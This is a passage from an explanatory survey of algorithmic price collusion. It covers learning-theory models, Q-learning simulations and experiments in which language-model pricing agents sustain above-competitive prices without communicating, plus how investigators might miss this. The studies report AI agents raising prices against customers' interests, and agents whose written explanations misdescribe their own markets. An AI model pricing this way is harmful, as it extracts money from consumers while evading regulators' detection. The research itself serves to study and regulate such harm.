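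A better-chosen lottery raises the price further. The second seller draws its price so that it exceeds *p* with probability 1 / (*e* × *p*), for every *p* from 1/*e* (about 0.37) up to 1. The learner then earns about 0.37 at any price in that range, so a slight adjustment to the lottery will draw it to a price just under 1. The second seller also earns about 0.37, from the rounds in which its price is lower. Buyers pay 2/*e*, or about 0.74, the figure Arunachaleswaran and colleagues reached numerically.

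Economists had mostly assumed that lasting high prices require either threats or a seller that fails to maximise its profit. Here the lottery does not depend on what the learner does, so it involves no threat. If the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret, each program is also very nearly the best reply to the other among all the programs its seller could have used.

The second seller doesn't undercut the learner because the gain would be temporary. Against a learner at 0.5, a steady price of 0.49 would earn almost four times as much as uniformly random pricing, but only until the learner adapted by lowering its price to 0.48. A critic could call that price cut effectively a punishment, but it is also how a competing seller should respond to a cheaper rival, so a rule against it would prohibit competition.

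If both sellers use learning programs, the outcome depends on which kind of regret the programs keep low. The regret described above is external regret, which compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Swap regret compares it with what the seller would have earned by replacing each price separately in the best way, such as charging 7.99 every time it had charged 8. The difference matters when the two sellers' prices move together. In the following example, there is one customer per round, supply costs nothing, and both sellers repeat the same four prices.

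| Round | Price both charge | Each earns | Would have earned at a fixed 7.99 | At a fixed 3.99 | At a fixed 1.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3.99 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 7.99 | 3.99 | 1.99 |
| Total | | 8 | 7.99 | 7.98 | 7.96 |

The average price is 4 and the cost is zero, but neither seller has any external regret, because no single price would have earned more than 8. Each does have a lot of swap regret, because charging 7.99 instead of 8 in the fourth round would have nearly doubled that round's profit.

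Two sellers without swap regret can't stay in such a pattern. At the highest price either of them regularly charges, a seller can at best tie, while a slightly lower price would have won the whole market. A program without swap regret therefore abandons that price. The same reasoning then applies to the next price down, and so on until only the lowest prices on the grid remain. According to Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, neither seller in this kind of market can earn more than the margin of a single price step.

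Low external regret is compatible with high prices but does not always lead to them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two programs of a common no-regret type, which nearly always charge the price that has done best on average so far, converge to the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning rules in every combination, including each with itself, and after ten million rounds 25 of the 28 markets had ended in the competitive region. In the clearest exception, two copies of UCB, a rule that rates rarely tried prices optimistically, stayed near the price ceiling.

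So prices stay high in the learner-and-optimiser model only if one seller is not a learner of the stricter kind. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), auditing both sellers for swap regret would catch the one setting prices by lottery. The audit would find nothing wrong if it covered only the learner.

### Independent programs that err together

To measure its regret, a seller has to work out what its other prices would have earned. Many learning programs don't try. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study programs that learn only about the action they have just taken. Their main example is Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs and updates it from experience. After taking action *a* and earning *r*, the program changes one entry:

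$$Q_a \leftarrow Q_a + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{a'} - Q_a\right)$$

The learning rate α sets how far a new result moves the estimate, and γ is the program's discount factor. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking one at random.

In their simplest pricing example, two firms with no costs can charge 0.50 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and the cheaper firm takes all of it. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. If they differ, the cheaper firm earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing, so the low price earns more whatever the rival charges. The discount factor is 0, so by the patience condition no threat could keep these programs at the high price.

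The programs can still collude. Suppose both charge 2 and have learned that this price earns a profit of 1. Occasionally one tries 0.50 and earns 1.25. Its profit estimate for the low price rises until it passes 1, and the program switches. The other program now earns nothing at 2, so it soon switches too. Both then earn only 0.625, and their estimates for the low price fall. With a learning rate of 0.05, an estimate of 1.05 falls below 1 in three rounds. Meanwhile, the programs rarely try the high price, so their estimates for it have hardly changed and still reflect the profit from when both firms charged 2. Both programs return to the high price at about the same time, before either has learned how little that price earns against a rival charging 0.50.

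Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs explore independently, but each one's profit depends on what both do, so their estimates rise and fall together.

More exploration would break the coupling. Banchio and Mantegazza work out how much in a game where two players each decide whether to put $2 into a pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then shared equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual. Two Q-learning programs can nevertheless go on cooperating most of the time if

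$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

When *g* is 1.8, the programs would have to act at random about two thirds of the time to rule this out. Researchers typically make them act at random 10 per cent of the time or less.

The coupling also disappears if a program updates all its estimates in every round, using what each price would have earned. Once both firms charge 0.50, such a program records that a price of 2 would have earned nothing, and it never goes back to 2. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that programs of this kind find the best action in any game where one action is always best. They extend the result to a market with 100 possible prices and a unit cost of 2, where the programs end up charging 2.03 or 2.13. To make these updates, a seller needs to know its rival's price, which online shops can often see, and how customers would have responded to a different price of its own,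 which they have to estimate.

The proofs treat learning as smooth and assume that both programs start with the same estimates. When the starting estimates differ, the system can behave chaotically, though its average behaviour is similar. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) argues that a smooth approximation can't explain the irregular, recurring swings that appear in simulations. This objection weakens the account of how prices move more than it weakens the basic finding that a program can overvalue the high price because it only has data from times when that price succeeded. Two sellers whose programs share this flaw have little reason to correct it, since it raises both their profits.

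### Two sellers that consult the same model

Sellers' prices can also move together because the sellers take advice from the same source. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers who ask the same large language model whether to charge a high or low price, and who both follow its recommendation. The payoffs match those of the pool game, with a number *r* between 1 and 2 in place of *g*. If *r* is 1.5, each seller earns 3 when both charge the high price and 2 when both charge the low price. When their prices differ, the low-priced seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5.

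Two parameters describe the language model. Its propensity, θ, is the probability that it is in a high-price mode in a given round. Its fidelity, ρ, is the probability that the recommendation a seller receives matches that mode, and it runs from 0.5, pure noise, to 1. Both sellers face the same mode, but the errors in their recommendations are independent. The chance that both receive a high recommendation is therefore

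$$\theta\rho^2 + (1-\theta)(1-\rho)^2$$

and the chance that they receive different ones is 2ρ(1 − ρ). From time to time the provider retrains the model on the results of both sellers. Retraining raises θ if high recommendations have earned more on average than low ones, and lowers it if they have earned less.

Suppose *r* is 1.5 and the model is equally likely to be in either mode.

| Fidelity | Average profit after a high recommendation | After a low recommendation | Effect of retraining |
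|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.37 | 2.63 | Lowers θ |
| 0.9 | 2.73 | 2.27 | Raises θ |

A seller acting alone would always gain by charging the low price. But retraining compares average results, and at high fidelity a seller who receives a high recommendation usually has a rival who received one too. The high price therefore appears to produce profit that came from the rival's high price.

Collusion becomes possible when fidelity exceeds a threshold:

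$$\rho_c = \frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

For *r* = 1.5, the threshold fidelity is 0.79. Below this threshold, retraining leads to low prices from any starting point, while above it the outcome depends on the model's starting propensity. At a fidelity of 0.9, a model that starts with a propensity under about 0.08 ends up recommending low prices, and one that starts higher settles at about 0.92. At a fidelity of exactly 1, any starting propensity between 0 and 1 leads to full collusion.

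The threshold is equivalent to the exploration limit in the pool game. A program that acts at random with probability ε departs from its preferred action in half of those random choices, which is equivalent to a fidelity of 1 − ε/2. In both models, high prices persist when the two sellers rarely act differently, because the data then contain few examples of what a seller earns by undercutting.

Cao and Hu argue that ordinary business practice raises fidelity. Companies that want consistent prices set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, at or near zero. Infrequent retraining, which uses larger batches of data, also makes the outcome more predictable, because noise in a small batch can move a model out of collusion by chance. The range of starting points from which either outcome is possible shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so four times the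 data roughly halves it.

The weakest assumption is the retraining. Cao and Hu point out that large providers collect users' conversations by default and train on them, but that is very different from adjusting a general-purpose model according to the profits of particular shops. They suggest that a provider could infer success from whether sellers keep following the advice, which would be a much weaker signal than profits. Cao and Hu also assume that sellers never experiment on their own, although a seller that did would quickly discover that undercutting is profitable.

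If prices rise because sellers rely on the same AI provider, using different providers should make the market more competitive. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, revised and retitled in June 2026) concludes that it does, as do noisier recommendations and sellers who sometimes ignore them. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds, in a model of personalised prices, that consumers do worse as firms' predictions become more correlated. Lee, however, put models from four providers into one market and found that mixing them did not in itself reduce collusion. One possible reason, given in Cao and Hu's first version, is that providers train on much the same texts and tune their models to similar standards. Another possibility is that language models reach high prices for reasons unrelated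 to a shared source.

### What an investigator would find

Regulators have traditionally looked for explicit collusion, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains, but none of these programs makes an agreement. Economists would instead look for punishment, for example by making one seller cut its price and watching whether its rivals retaliate. In the allergy market, the fastest retailers would match part of the cut, as any competitor might. The seller that draws its prices from a lottery would not react at all. Both would pass the test even though their customers were paying too much. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article that MacKay co-wrote, treats such overpricing as a separate kind of harm because it can arise without collusion.

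Spontaneous coupling could lead an investigator to see retaliation where there is none. Prices would fall and recover together, much as they do in the price wars that sustain a cartel in Green and Porter's model, but the programs keep no record of a rival's conduct and so cannot retaliate against it. If two sellers shared a language model, the records would show them separately following advice, and the occasional low recommendation would give them what Cao and Hu call plausible deniability.

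To detect the harm from unequal speeds or a pricing lottery, an authority would have to compare actual prices with competitive ones. It would need to estimate demand and marginal cost, which raises the same difficulties as in the studies of American markups.

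## Simulations with reinforcement-learning programs

Unlike the Q-learning programs in Banchio and Mantegazza's theory, a program that remembers the last round's prices could punish a rival for undercutting it. Theory is little help in predicting what two such programs will do, because each is learning about a rival that is still changing. Economists have therefore let them compete in simulated markets to see what prices they reach.

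### How a Q-learning program chooses a price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) describe the best-known of these simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers each choose from 15 prices, and each seller's program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the sellers could have charged in the previous round and a column for every price it could charge next. The table therefore has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that column's price after that row's pair, then choosing the prices with the highest estimates in later rounds.

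In each round the program finds the row *s* for last round's prices, charges a price *a* and earns a profit π. The prices that the two sellers have just charged determine its next row, *s′*. It then revises the one entry it used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

As before, α is the learning rate, and the discount factor is now written δ. The new evidence, in square brackets, is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best entry in the new row.

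Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and both sellers charged 1.78 last round. The program's estimate for charging 1.62 then is 6.00. It charges 1.62, earns 0.354, and moves to a row whose best entry is 6.10. These give a new value of 0.354 + 0.95 × 6.10 = 6.15, so the estimate rises to 6.02. The other 3,374 entries do not change.

The rival's response affects the table through the value of the new row. If the rival tends to cut its price after a price of 1.62, the program earns less in the following rounds and the entries in that row fall. Over many visits, this also lowers the estimate for undercutting from a price of 1.78. A program could so learn that undercutting is unprofitable, although nothing in the table represents a threat.

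Calvano and colleagues' programs also explore, but less and less as time passes. In round *t*, they pick a price at random with probability

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

In their main experiment β is 0.000004. The programs choose at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds, 14 per cent after 500,000 and 2 per cent after a million, and by the end they have almost stopped experimenting.

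### The founding result

The market is the logit market of the first section with two sellers instead of four, which makes the competitive price 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. The 15 prices run from 1.43 to 1.97. The programs start with no information about demand, and each is designed to maximize only its own profit. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and exploration. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds, which took 850,000 rounds on average with both settings at their midpoints.

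The collusion index was 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the settings. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly price. In just over a quarter of the main sessions, both programs charged the same price round after round. In the rest, they settled on two different prices or moved through a short cycle.

High prices alone were weak evidence of collusion. Waltman and Kaymak had found in 2008 that Q-learning programs restrict output, but the effect was larger when the programs had no memory and no concern for the future. Such programs cannot collude by threatening each other, so the programs had probably just failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues ran a similar check, but their programs priced close to competitively when they had no memory. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 also reduced the index to 0.16, close to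 the value of about 0.12 it would have if both programs charged the nearest available price above the competitive one.

They then tested directly whether the programs punished price cuts. They let a pair of programs settle, forced one to undercut the other for a single round, and then let both continue with what they had learned. The rival cut its price in the next round. From a starting price of 1.78, it dropped to about 1.54 however large the first cut had been. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and it was profitable in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

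After a small forced price cut, both programs went on to charge even less than the cut price. Calvano and colleagues argued that a system merely returning to a stable price would not first drop further, and concluded that the programs had learned genuine tacit collusion.

| Version of the market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Main experiment, two sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
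| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Identical products | Above 0.77 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

The index falls with more sellers partly because the programs learned less well. The table grows to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three programs explore for longer, the index rose to about 0.75. The patience condition does not explain the fall, because four sellers in this market can sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor is at least 0.56, and these programs had 0.95.

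This is the founding result of research on algorithmic collusion, and its simulated market has become the field's standard benchmark, according to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced the high prices in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 new pairs of programs, whose prices ended up about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. That corresponds to a profit-based index of about 0.87, close to the original 0.85. They also reproduced the forced-deviation pattern but reject the conclusion that it shows punishment.

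### Sellers that take turns

Two competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at exactly the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, each with only its rival's current price as input. The products are identical and cost nothing to supply. The programs choose from seven prices between 0 and 1, and the monopoly price is 0.5.

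After 500,000 rounds, 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs had reached what he calls a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive level and neither program could have earned more by changing only its own strategy. In 241 of these runs, the programs charged the full monopoly price. When Klein forced one program to undercut in those runs, prices spiralled down but returned to the monopoly level within a few rounds, and the program that had undercut lost money overall. His benchmark for competition was demanding because sellers who take turns setting prices can be expected to undercut each other step by step until one raises its price again, and this cycle already earns about half the monopoly profit.

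With 25 possible prices, the programs hardly ever reached an equilibrium. They fell into price cycles in which the same program always made the costly move of raising its price again, and the other profited from it. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but in a typical run one of the two programs could have earned more.

### Programs that trade

Informed traders in a financial market face a similar temptation. Each profits from private information, but heavy trading moves the price and reveals that information. They earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously, but any one of them would gain by trading more. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which reinforcement-learning programs replace these traders. The programs sustained collusive profits without any agreement or communication, and prices became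 less efficient.

Dou and colleagues found two causes of collusion. One is a price-trigger strategy like the one Green and Porter described, in which programs trade aggressively for a while after a suspicious market price. It appears when many investors trade without regard to information and random trading adds little noise to the price. Under other conditions, the cause is a learning bias they call over-pruning. A program drops a strategy after poor results and rarely tries it again, so it does not find out whether the results were bad luck.

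Economists would count only the price-trigger strategy as collusion, because over-pruning involves no threat. But over-pruning makes noise a weaker protection than Stigler's theory would suggest, because these programs kept their high profits even where price triggers did not work.

### Punishment or habit

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that Q-learning poses a cartel risk in practice. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, they find that a price can fall after a cut and then recover even when the programs' strategies are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme. The forced-deviation test alone therefore can't settle whether the programs are colluding.

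Epivent and Lambin forced prices up in Calvano and colleagues' market and found that increases set off the same price wars as cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by raising one seller's price to the monopoly level for a round. The rival cut its own price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51. A human cartel has no reason to punish a member for charging too much. But the result is only suggestive because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, a rule that punishes every departure from the usual price can still be part of an equilibrium.

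They also traced where prices went from each of the 225 possible starting points. In nine pairs out of ten, every starting point led back to the same price or cycle. They regard this as their pivotal test, because such a pair would return to its old prices after any disturbance. The test seems weaker than that, because Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same thing in 92 per cent of their sessions, and a punishment scheme that always ends in a return to the old prices would produce the same result.

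The strongest evidence against effective punishment is that a seller can profit from undercutting if it uses the right strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one program's strategy fixed and calculated its rival's most profitable response. On average, that response earned 17.5 per cent more than the rival's existing strategy, and in 1,023 of 1,024 pairs at least one program could have gained by changing strategy. Calvano and colleagues had estimated the average loss from imperfect play at only 0.2 per cent and concluded that their programs would be very hard to exploit.

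As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier procedure, the two figures measure different things. The 0.2 per cent comes from changing the price once and then returning to the learned strategy, while the 17.5 per cent comes from a complete plan that accounts for the rival's reactions and may keep undercutting. A single cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of their pairs as well. The learned response deters a seller who cuts once and then returns to the learned strategy, but not one who plans ahead. They conclude that prices stay high because, once exploration has faded, neither program tries the profitable plan.

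Most of the programs also failed to cooperate when their opponent did. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a hand-written grim-trigger rule that started at the high price. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut the rule, and they never got the high price back.

Most of these pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds, with regular restarts that the original programs did not have. Five more pairs trained until they settled, as in the original study, and the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent against them. Five pairs are too few to establish the size of the gap.

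Klein's results suggest that the size of the table matters a great deal. When it had 49 entries, two thirds of his runs reached a collusive equilibrium that passed the full test, in which no alternative plan earns more. Almost none did when it had 625. With the 3,375 entries of the standard market, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one pair in 1,024 that did. It seems that Q-learning programs can learn real collusion when they have few enough situations to master, and otherwise tend to settle into high prices that a rival with a better strategy could profitably undercut. The markets also differ in timing and demand, so the comparison is rough.

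Customers pay too much whether the programs punish price cuts or are merely stuck at high prices. Punishment would deter a new seller that experimented freely, but such a seller could profit by undercutting programs that are stuck, which might bring prices down.

### Too little exploration

If the programs keep their prices high because they have stopped experimenting, more experimenting should lower them. Abada and Lambin studied Q-learning programs that trade and store a good under conditions modelled on energy markets. The programs' profits looked collusive, and Lee cites the study as showing that too little experimenting can produce such outcomes. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that in later work by Abada and others, Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude at all.

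Calvano and colleagues found almost the reverse: their index tended to be highest when the programs explored extensively. These results may be compatible. Exploration in their simulation always fades to nothing, so when it fades more slowly, the programs get better estimates but are still undisturbed at the end. A program that keeps choosing at random permanently disturbs its rival and loses some profit each time, so its owner would have little reason to want it to continue.

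Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had short-sighted programs update their estimate of every price in every round, using the profit each price would have earned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that prices fell to the competitive level. This suggests that the high prices arose because the programs had not evaluated the prices they didn't charge.

Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, arguing that the two sets of programs explore differently. Some explore mechanically, starting with very high estimates for every price, trying each price until its estimate drops, and then stopping. The resulting high prices are spurious, because the programs have overlooked a profitable cut. Calvano and colleagues maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. They had seen the effect of mechanical exploration in their own market, where programs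 with high starting estimates and no random choices colluded almost perfectly.

Short-sighted programs are a poor test of collusion, as the reply says, because threats about the future cannot influence them. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found profitable plans to use against programs that had explored at random, so random exploration, too, evidently leaves some gains from undercutting undiscovered.

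### Too long to learn

Den Boer and colleagues object that Q-learning takes so long to find collusive equilibria that they are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 rounds ahead is worth 0.6 per cent of profit today, and profit 850,000 rounds ahead is worth almost nothing, so a firm with that objective would never wait for the training to finish. If a seller changed its price once a minute, 850,000 rounds would take about 19 months, and at one change an hour, 97 years.

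Very short rounds would justify a discount factor much closer to 1, since a firm hardly cares whether it is paid now or in a minute. But Klein found that learning breaks down when the discount factor is too close to 1, because old estimates then carry too much weight.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that the speed of learning was an open issue and offered several partial answers. Profits begin to rise well before the programs settle. Companies could also train a program in a simulated market before using it. To test whether the training would carry over, the researchers gave fully trained programs new partners. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. At one price change a minute, a tenth would be about two months.

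Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the exchange of partners with learning switched off. Prices fell from 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. The programs' learning is therefore almost entirely specific to one partner, and they lose most of the benefit of training in advance when paired with a new one. The recovery that Calvano and colleagues observed had to take place in the live market, at the sellers' expense.

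Faster learning methods might shorten the time programs take to learn to collude. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, so one result can inform the estimates for many similar situations. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Hettich in which deep Q-learning gave results similar to those of Calvano and colleagues. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) adds that it seemed to learn collusion more quickly than ordinary Q-learning, though final profits were lower. When one program of each type competed in a market, the deep Q-learning program exploited the ordinary one and they did not collude.

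That last result is relevant to den Boer and colleagues' further complaint that the standard simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm. Real firms choose their software separately and can replace it. Most pairings of standard learning rules in Bichler and colleagues' 2026 tournament ended in competitive prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* also reports little evidence that companies use Q-learning much for pricing, and Klein himself presents the method as a proof of concept. The simulations are good evidence that profit-seeking programs can arrive at high prices without instructions to collude, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in shops.

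### People in the same position

Laboratory experiments show how much people collude when they can't communicate. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) is usually cited, including by Lee, for the finding that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. Calvano and colleagues quote Potters and Suetens's survey of the early experiments, in which tacit collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Calvano and colleagues' programs still had an index of 0.56 with four sellers.

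The contrast between people and programs is less sharp than it first appears. Calvano and colleagues note that in some more recent experiments, three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs did. The conditions also differ greatly, because people in a laboratory play for an hour or two and the programs play for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Experiments that compare people and algorithms directly are more informative, and Lee cites two: Werner (2021) and Kasberger and colleagues (2026).

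With only two sellers, the programs may have no advantage over people. Klein compared his results with an earlier experiment by Leufkens and Peeters, in which people took turns setting prices in the same kind of market, and found that Q-learning did not outperform the human participants.

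## Experiments with language models that cannot communicate

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices, and most of what they learn is useless against a new rival. Language models don't have this handicap because they are already trained on huge amounts of text, some of it about pricing, so a shop could let one set its prices straight away. Several research groups have tested whether these models keep prices high when they cannot exchange messages and nobody has told them to collude.

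### How the experiments work

Each seller has a pricing agent, a program that uses a language model to set prices without human help. In every round, the experimenters' software sends the model a prompt containing its instructions and all the information it may use. The experimenters instruct the model to maximise long-run profit. They usually give it the unit cost, past prices, and the seller's own sales and profits, but they don't mention collusion or reveal how demand depends on price.

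The model outputs a price. It retains no information between rounds, so it also writes short notes on what it has learned and its plans, and the software copies these into the next prompt.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) introduced this design in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They used the two-seller logit market in which Calvano and colleagues had tested Q-learning. The competitive price in that market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the agents could see the most recent 100.

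### How much the wording and the model matter

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The first also included a reminder not to undermine profitability. The second allowed for risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each prompt 21 times with OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024.

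Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. Under the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and profits gave a collusion index of about 0.55. Under the first, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The second prompt's extra sentence about selling more at a lower price gave the model no new information, since agents with the first prompt also said that lower prices sell more when asked. A shopkeeper could write either prompt without thinking about competition, and a regulator would have no obvious reason to object to one more than the other.

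In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. The average price over 21 runs was 1.79, but the average profit gives an index of only 0.43. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 throughout would have had an index of about 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs, sellers or rounds. The newer model still set prices above the competitive level, but firms using it earned less profit than firms using GPT-4 would have.

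The choice of model can matter more than the wording. Lee tested four models in the four-seller market, using copies of the same model for all four sellers in each run. Each model had 20 runs of 200 rounds. Each was its provider's cheapest, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. As before, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Model used by all four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | What usually happened |
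|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | Settled near the monopoly outcome within 15 rounds |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 runs near monopoly profit, 4 stuck at 3.00 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | Half the runs near the competitive price, half between 1.6 and 2.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 14 runs drifted far above the monopoly price |

Most of the GPT runs ended at prices between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers stopped buying and the sellers lost money as a result. This outcome isn't a sign of competition. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, and prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last.

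### Threats or inertia

Fear of punishment sustains tacit collusion, so Fish and colleagues searched GPT-4's written plans for signs of that fear. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 treated a price war as something to avoid, and 60 per cent of the 221 were written under the prompt that led to higher prices.

To test whether sentences about avoiding price wars affect prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with such a sentence, erased its other notes, and had the model choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, it charged 0.039 more on average than it had the first time, a small increase compared with the monopoly margin of 0.93.

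The content of the planted sentences does seem to affect prices. Erasing the notes might have raised the price by itself, but when the researchers erased the notes in the same way and planted sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038. A written worry about price wars makes the next price slightly higher. It is unclear how much of the overall rise in prices comes from such worries, especially since the agents rarely wrote them down.

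Fish and colleagues have weaker evidence of actual punishment. After round 100, an agent with the first prompt responded to a 10-cent cut by its rival with a cut of about 1 cent in the next round, and one with the second prompt hardly responded. They regard this as consistent with rewards and punishments. But near the competitive price in this market, a seller that cared only about the coming round would profit most by answering a 10-cent cut with a cut of about 4 cents. Even if the rival's price stayed down, the agents' response would build up to only about 2 cents, which looks more like inertia than retaliation.

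Lee's data are consistent with this. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their price about half the time after a rival newly undercut them. Later, Gemini agents did so only 22 per cent of the time and Claude agents 18 per cent. Their markets stayed at whatever price they had reached when the agents stopped reacting, much like the Q-learning programs that were stuck at high prices. A new seller could probably undercut such agents for a long time before they responded.

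The agents' explanations don't settle the question because, as Lee points out, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. They can also be wrong about the market. The Gemini agents stuck at 3.00 described a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave, although each was earning less than half the competitive profit and would have gained by cutting its price. DeepSeek agents wrote of tacit collusion even in runs that had settled near the competitive price. The planted sentences are better evidence than the notes alone because the experimenters changed the text and then observed the price.

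### Two firms that each give up a product

Firms can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) let two firms choose how much of each of two products to make, instead of setting prices. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. In the main version, the first firm can make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the second firm's costs are reversed.

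If neither firm looks beyond the current round, both firms make both products. Each sells about 47 units of the product it makes at lower cost and 27 of the other, both prices are 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444. If each firm instead gives up its higher-cost product and sells 60 units of the other, the monopoly quantity, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm could then earn another 200 by resuming production of the product it gave up, which would reduce its rival's profit by 600. By the patience condition, the threat of a return to full competition is enough to deter this if the firm's discount factor is above 0.36.

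Lin and colleagues tested six models, each paired with a copy of itself for 50 rounds. Many pairs divided the products between them, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm consumers. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each product ended up with a single seller, and consumers' benefit was 73 per cent of its competitive level, compared with 67 per cent under full monopoly. Each product still had a single seller when the firms' costs differed by only 1, so a large cost advantage isn't needed to explain the split.

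The agents never returned to a product they had given up. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood a return would provoke retaliation. But an agent that merely repeated what had been profitable would not return either, and that explanation deserves at least as much weight, given how slowly the agents in the pricing experiments reacted.

### Unequal patience

Collusion is easiest between two copies of one model with the same instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested whether it persists when the sellers differ. Their main agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The researchers put a discount factor in each prompt and ran every condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. A run ended early if the prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

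Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at a price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. Two agents with a discount factor of 0 settled at the competitive price. When one of each competed, the average price was 1.62, or 10 per cent above the competitive price.

The experiment is based on the grim trigger, a strategy in which sellers keep prices high until one undercuts the others, then compete permanently. It works only if every seller is patient enough, as measured by its discount factor, the weight it gives to future profits. In the two-seller market, each seller needs a discount factor of at least 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price, so a patient seller can't make up for a rival with a discount factor of 0.

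Strictly, the theory predicts that unequal patience should remove the whole price rise, not just half. The remaining half may not be collusion. If the impatient agent always picks its best immediate reply to the other's price, a patient seller that anticipates this earns the most by charging about 1.64, and the impatient one replies with about 1.55. This happens for the same reason that a slow seller charges more when a faster one follows it. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60.

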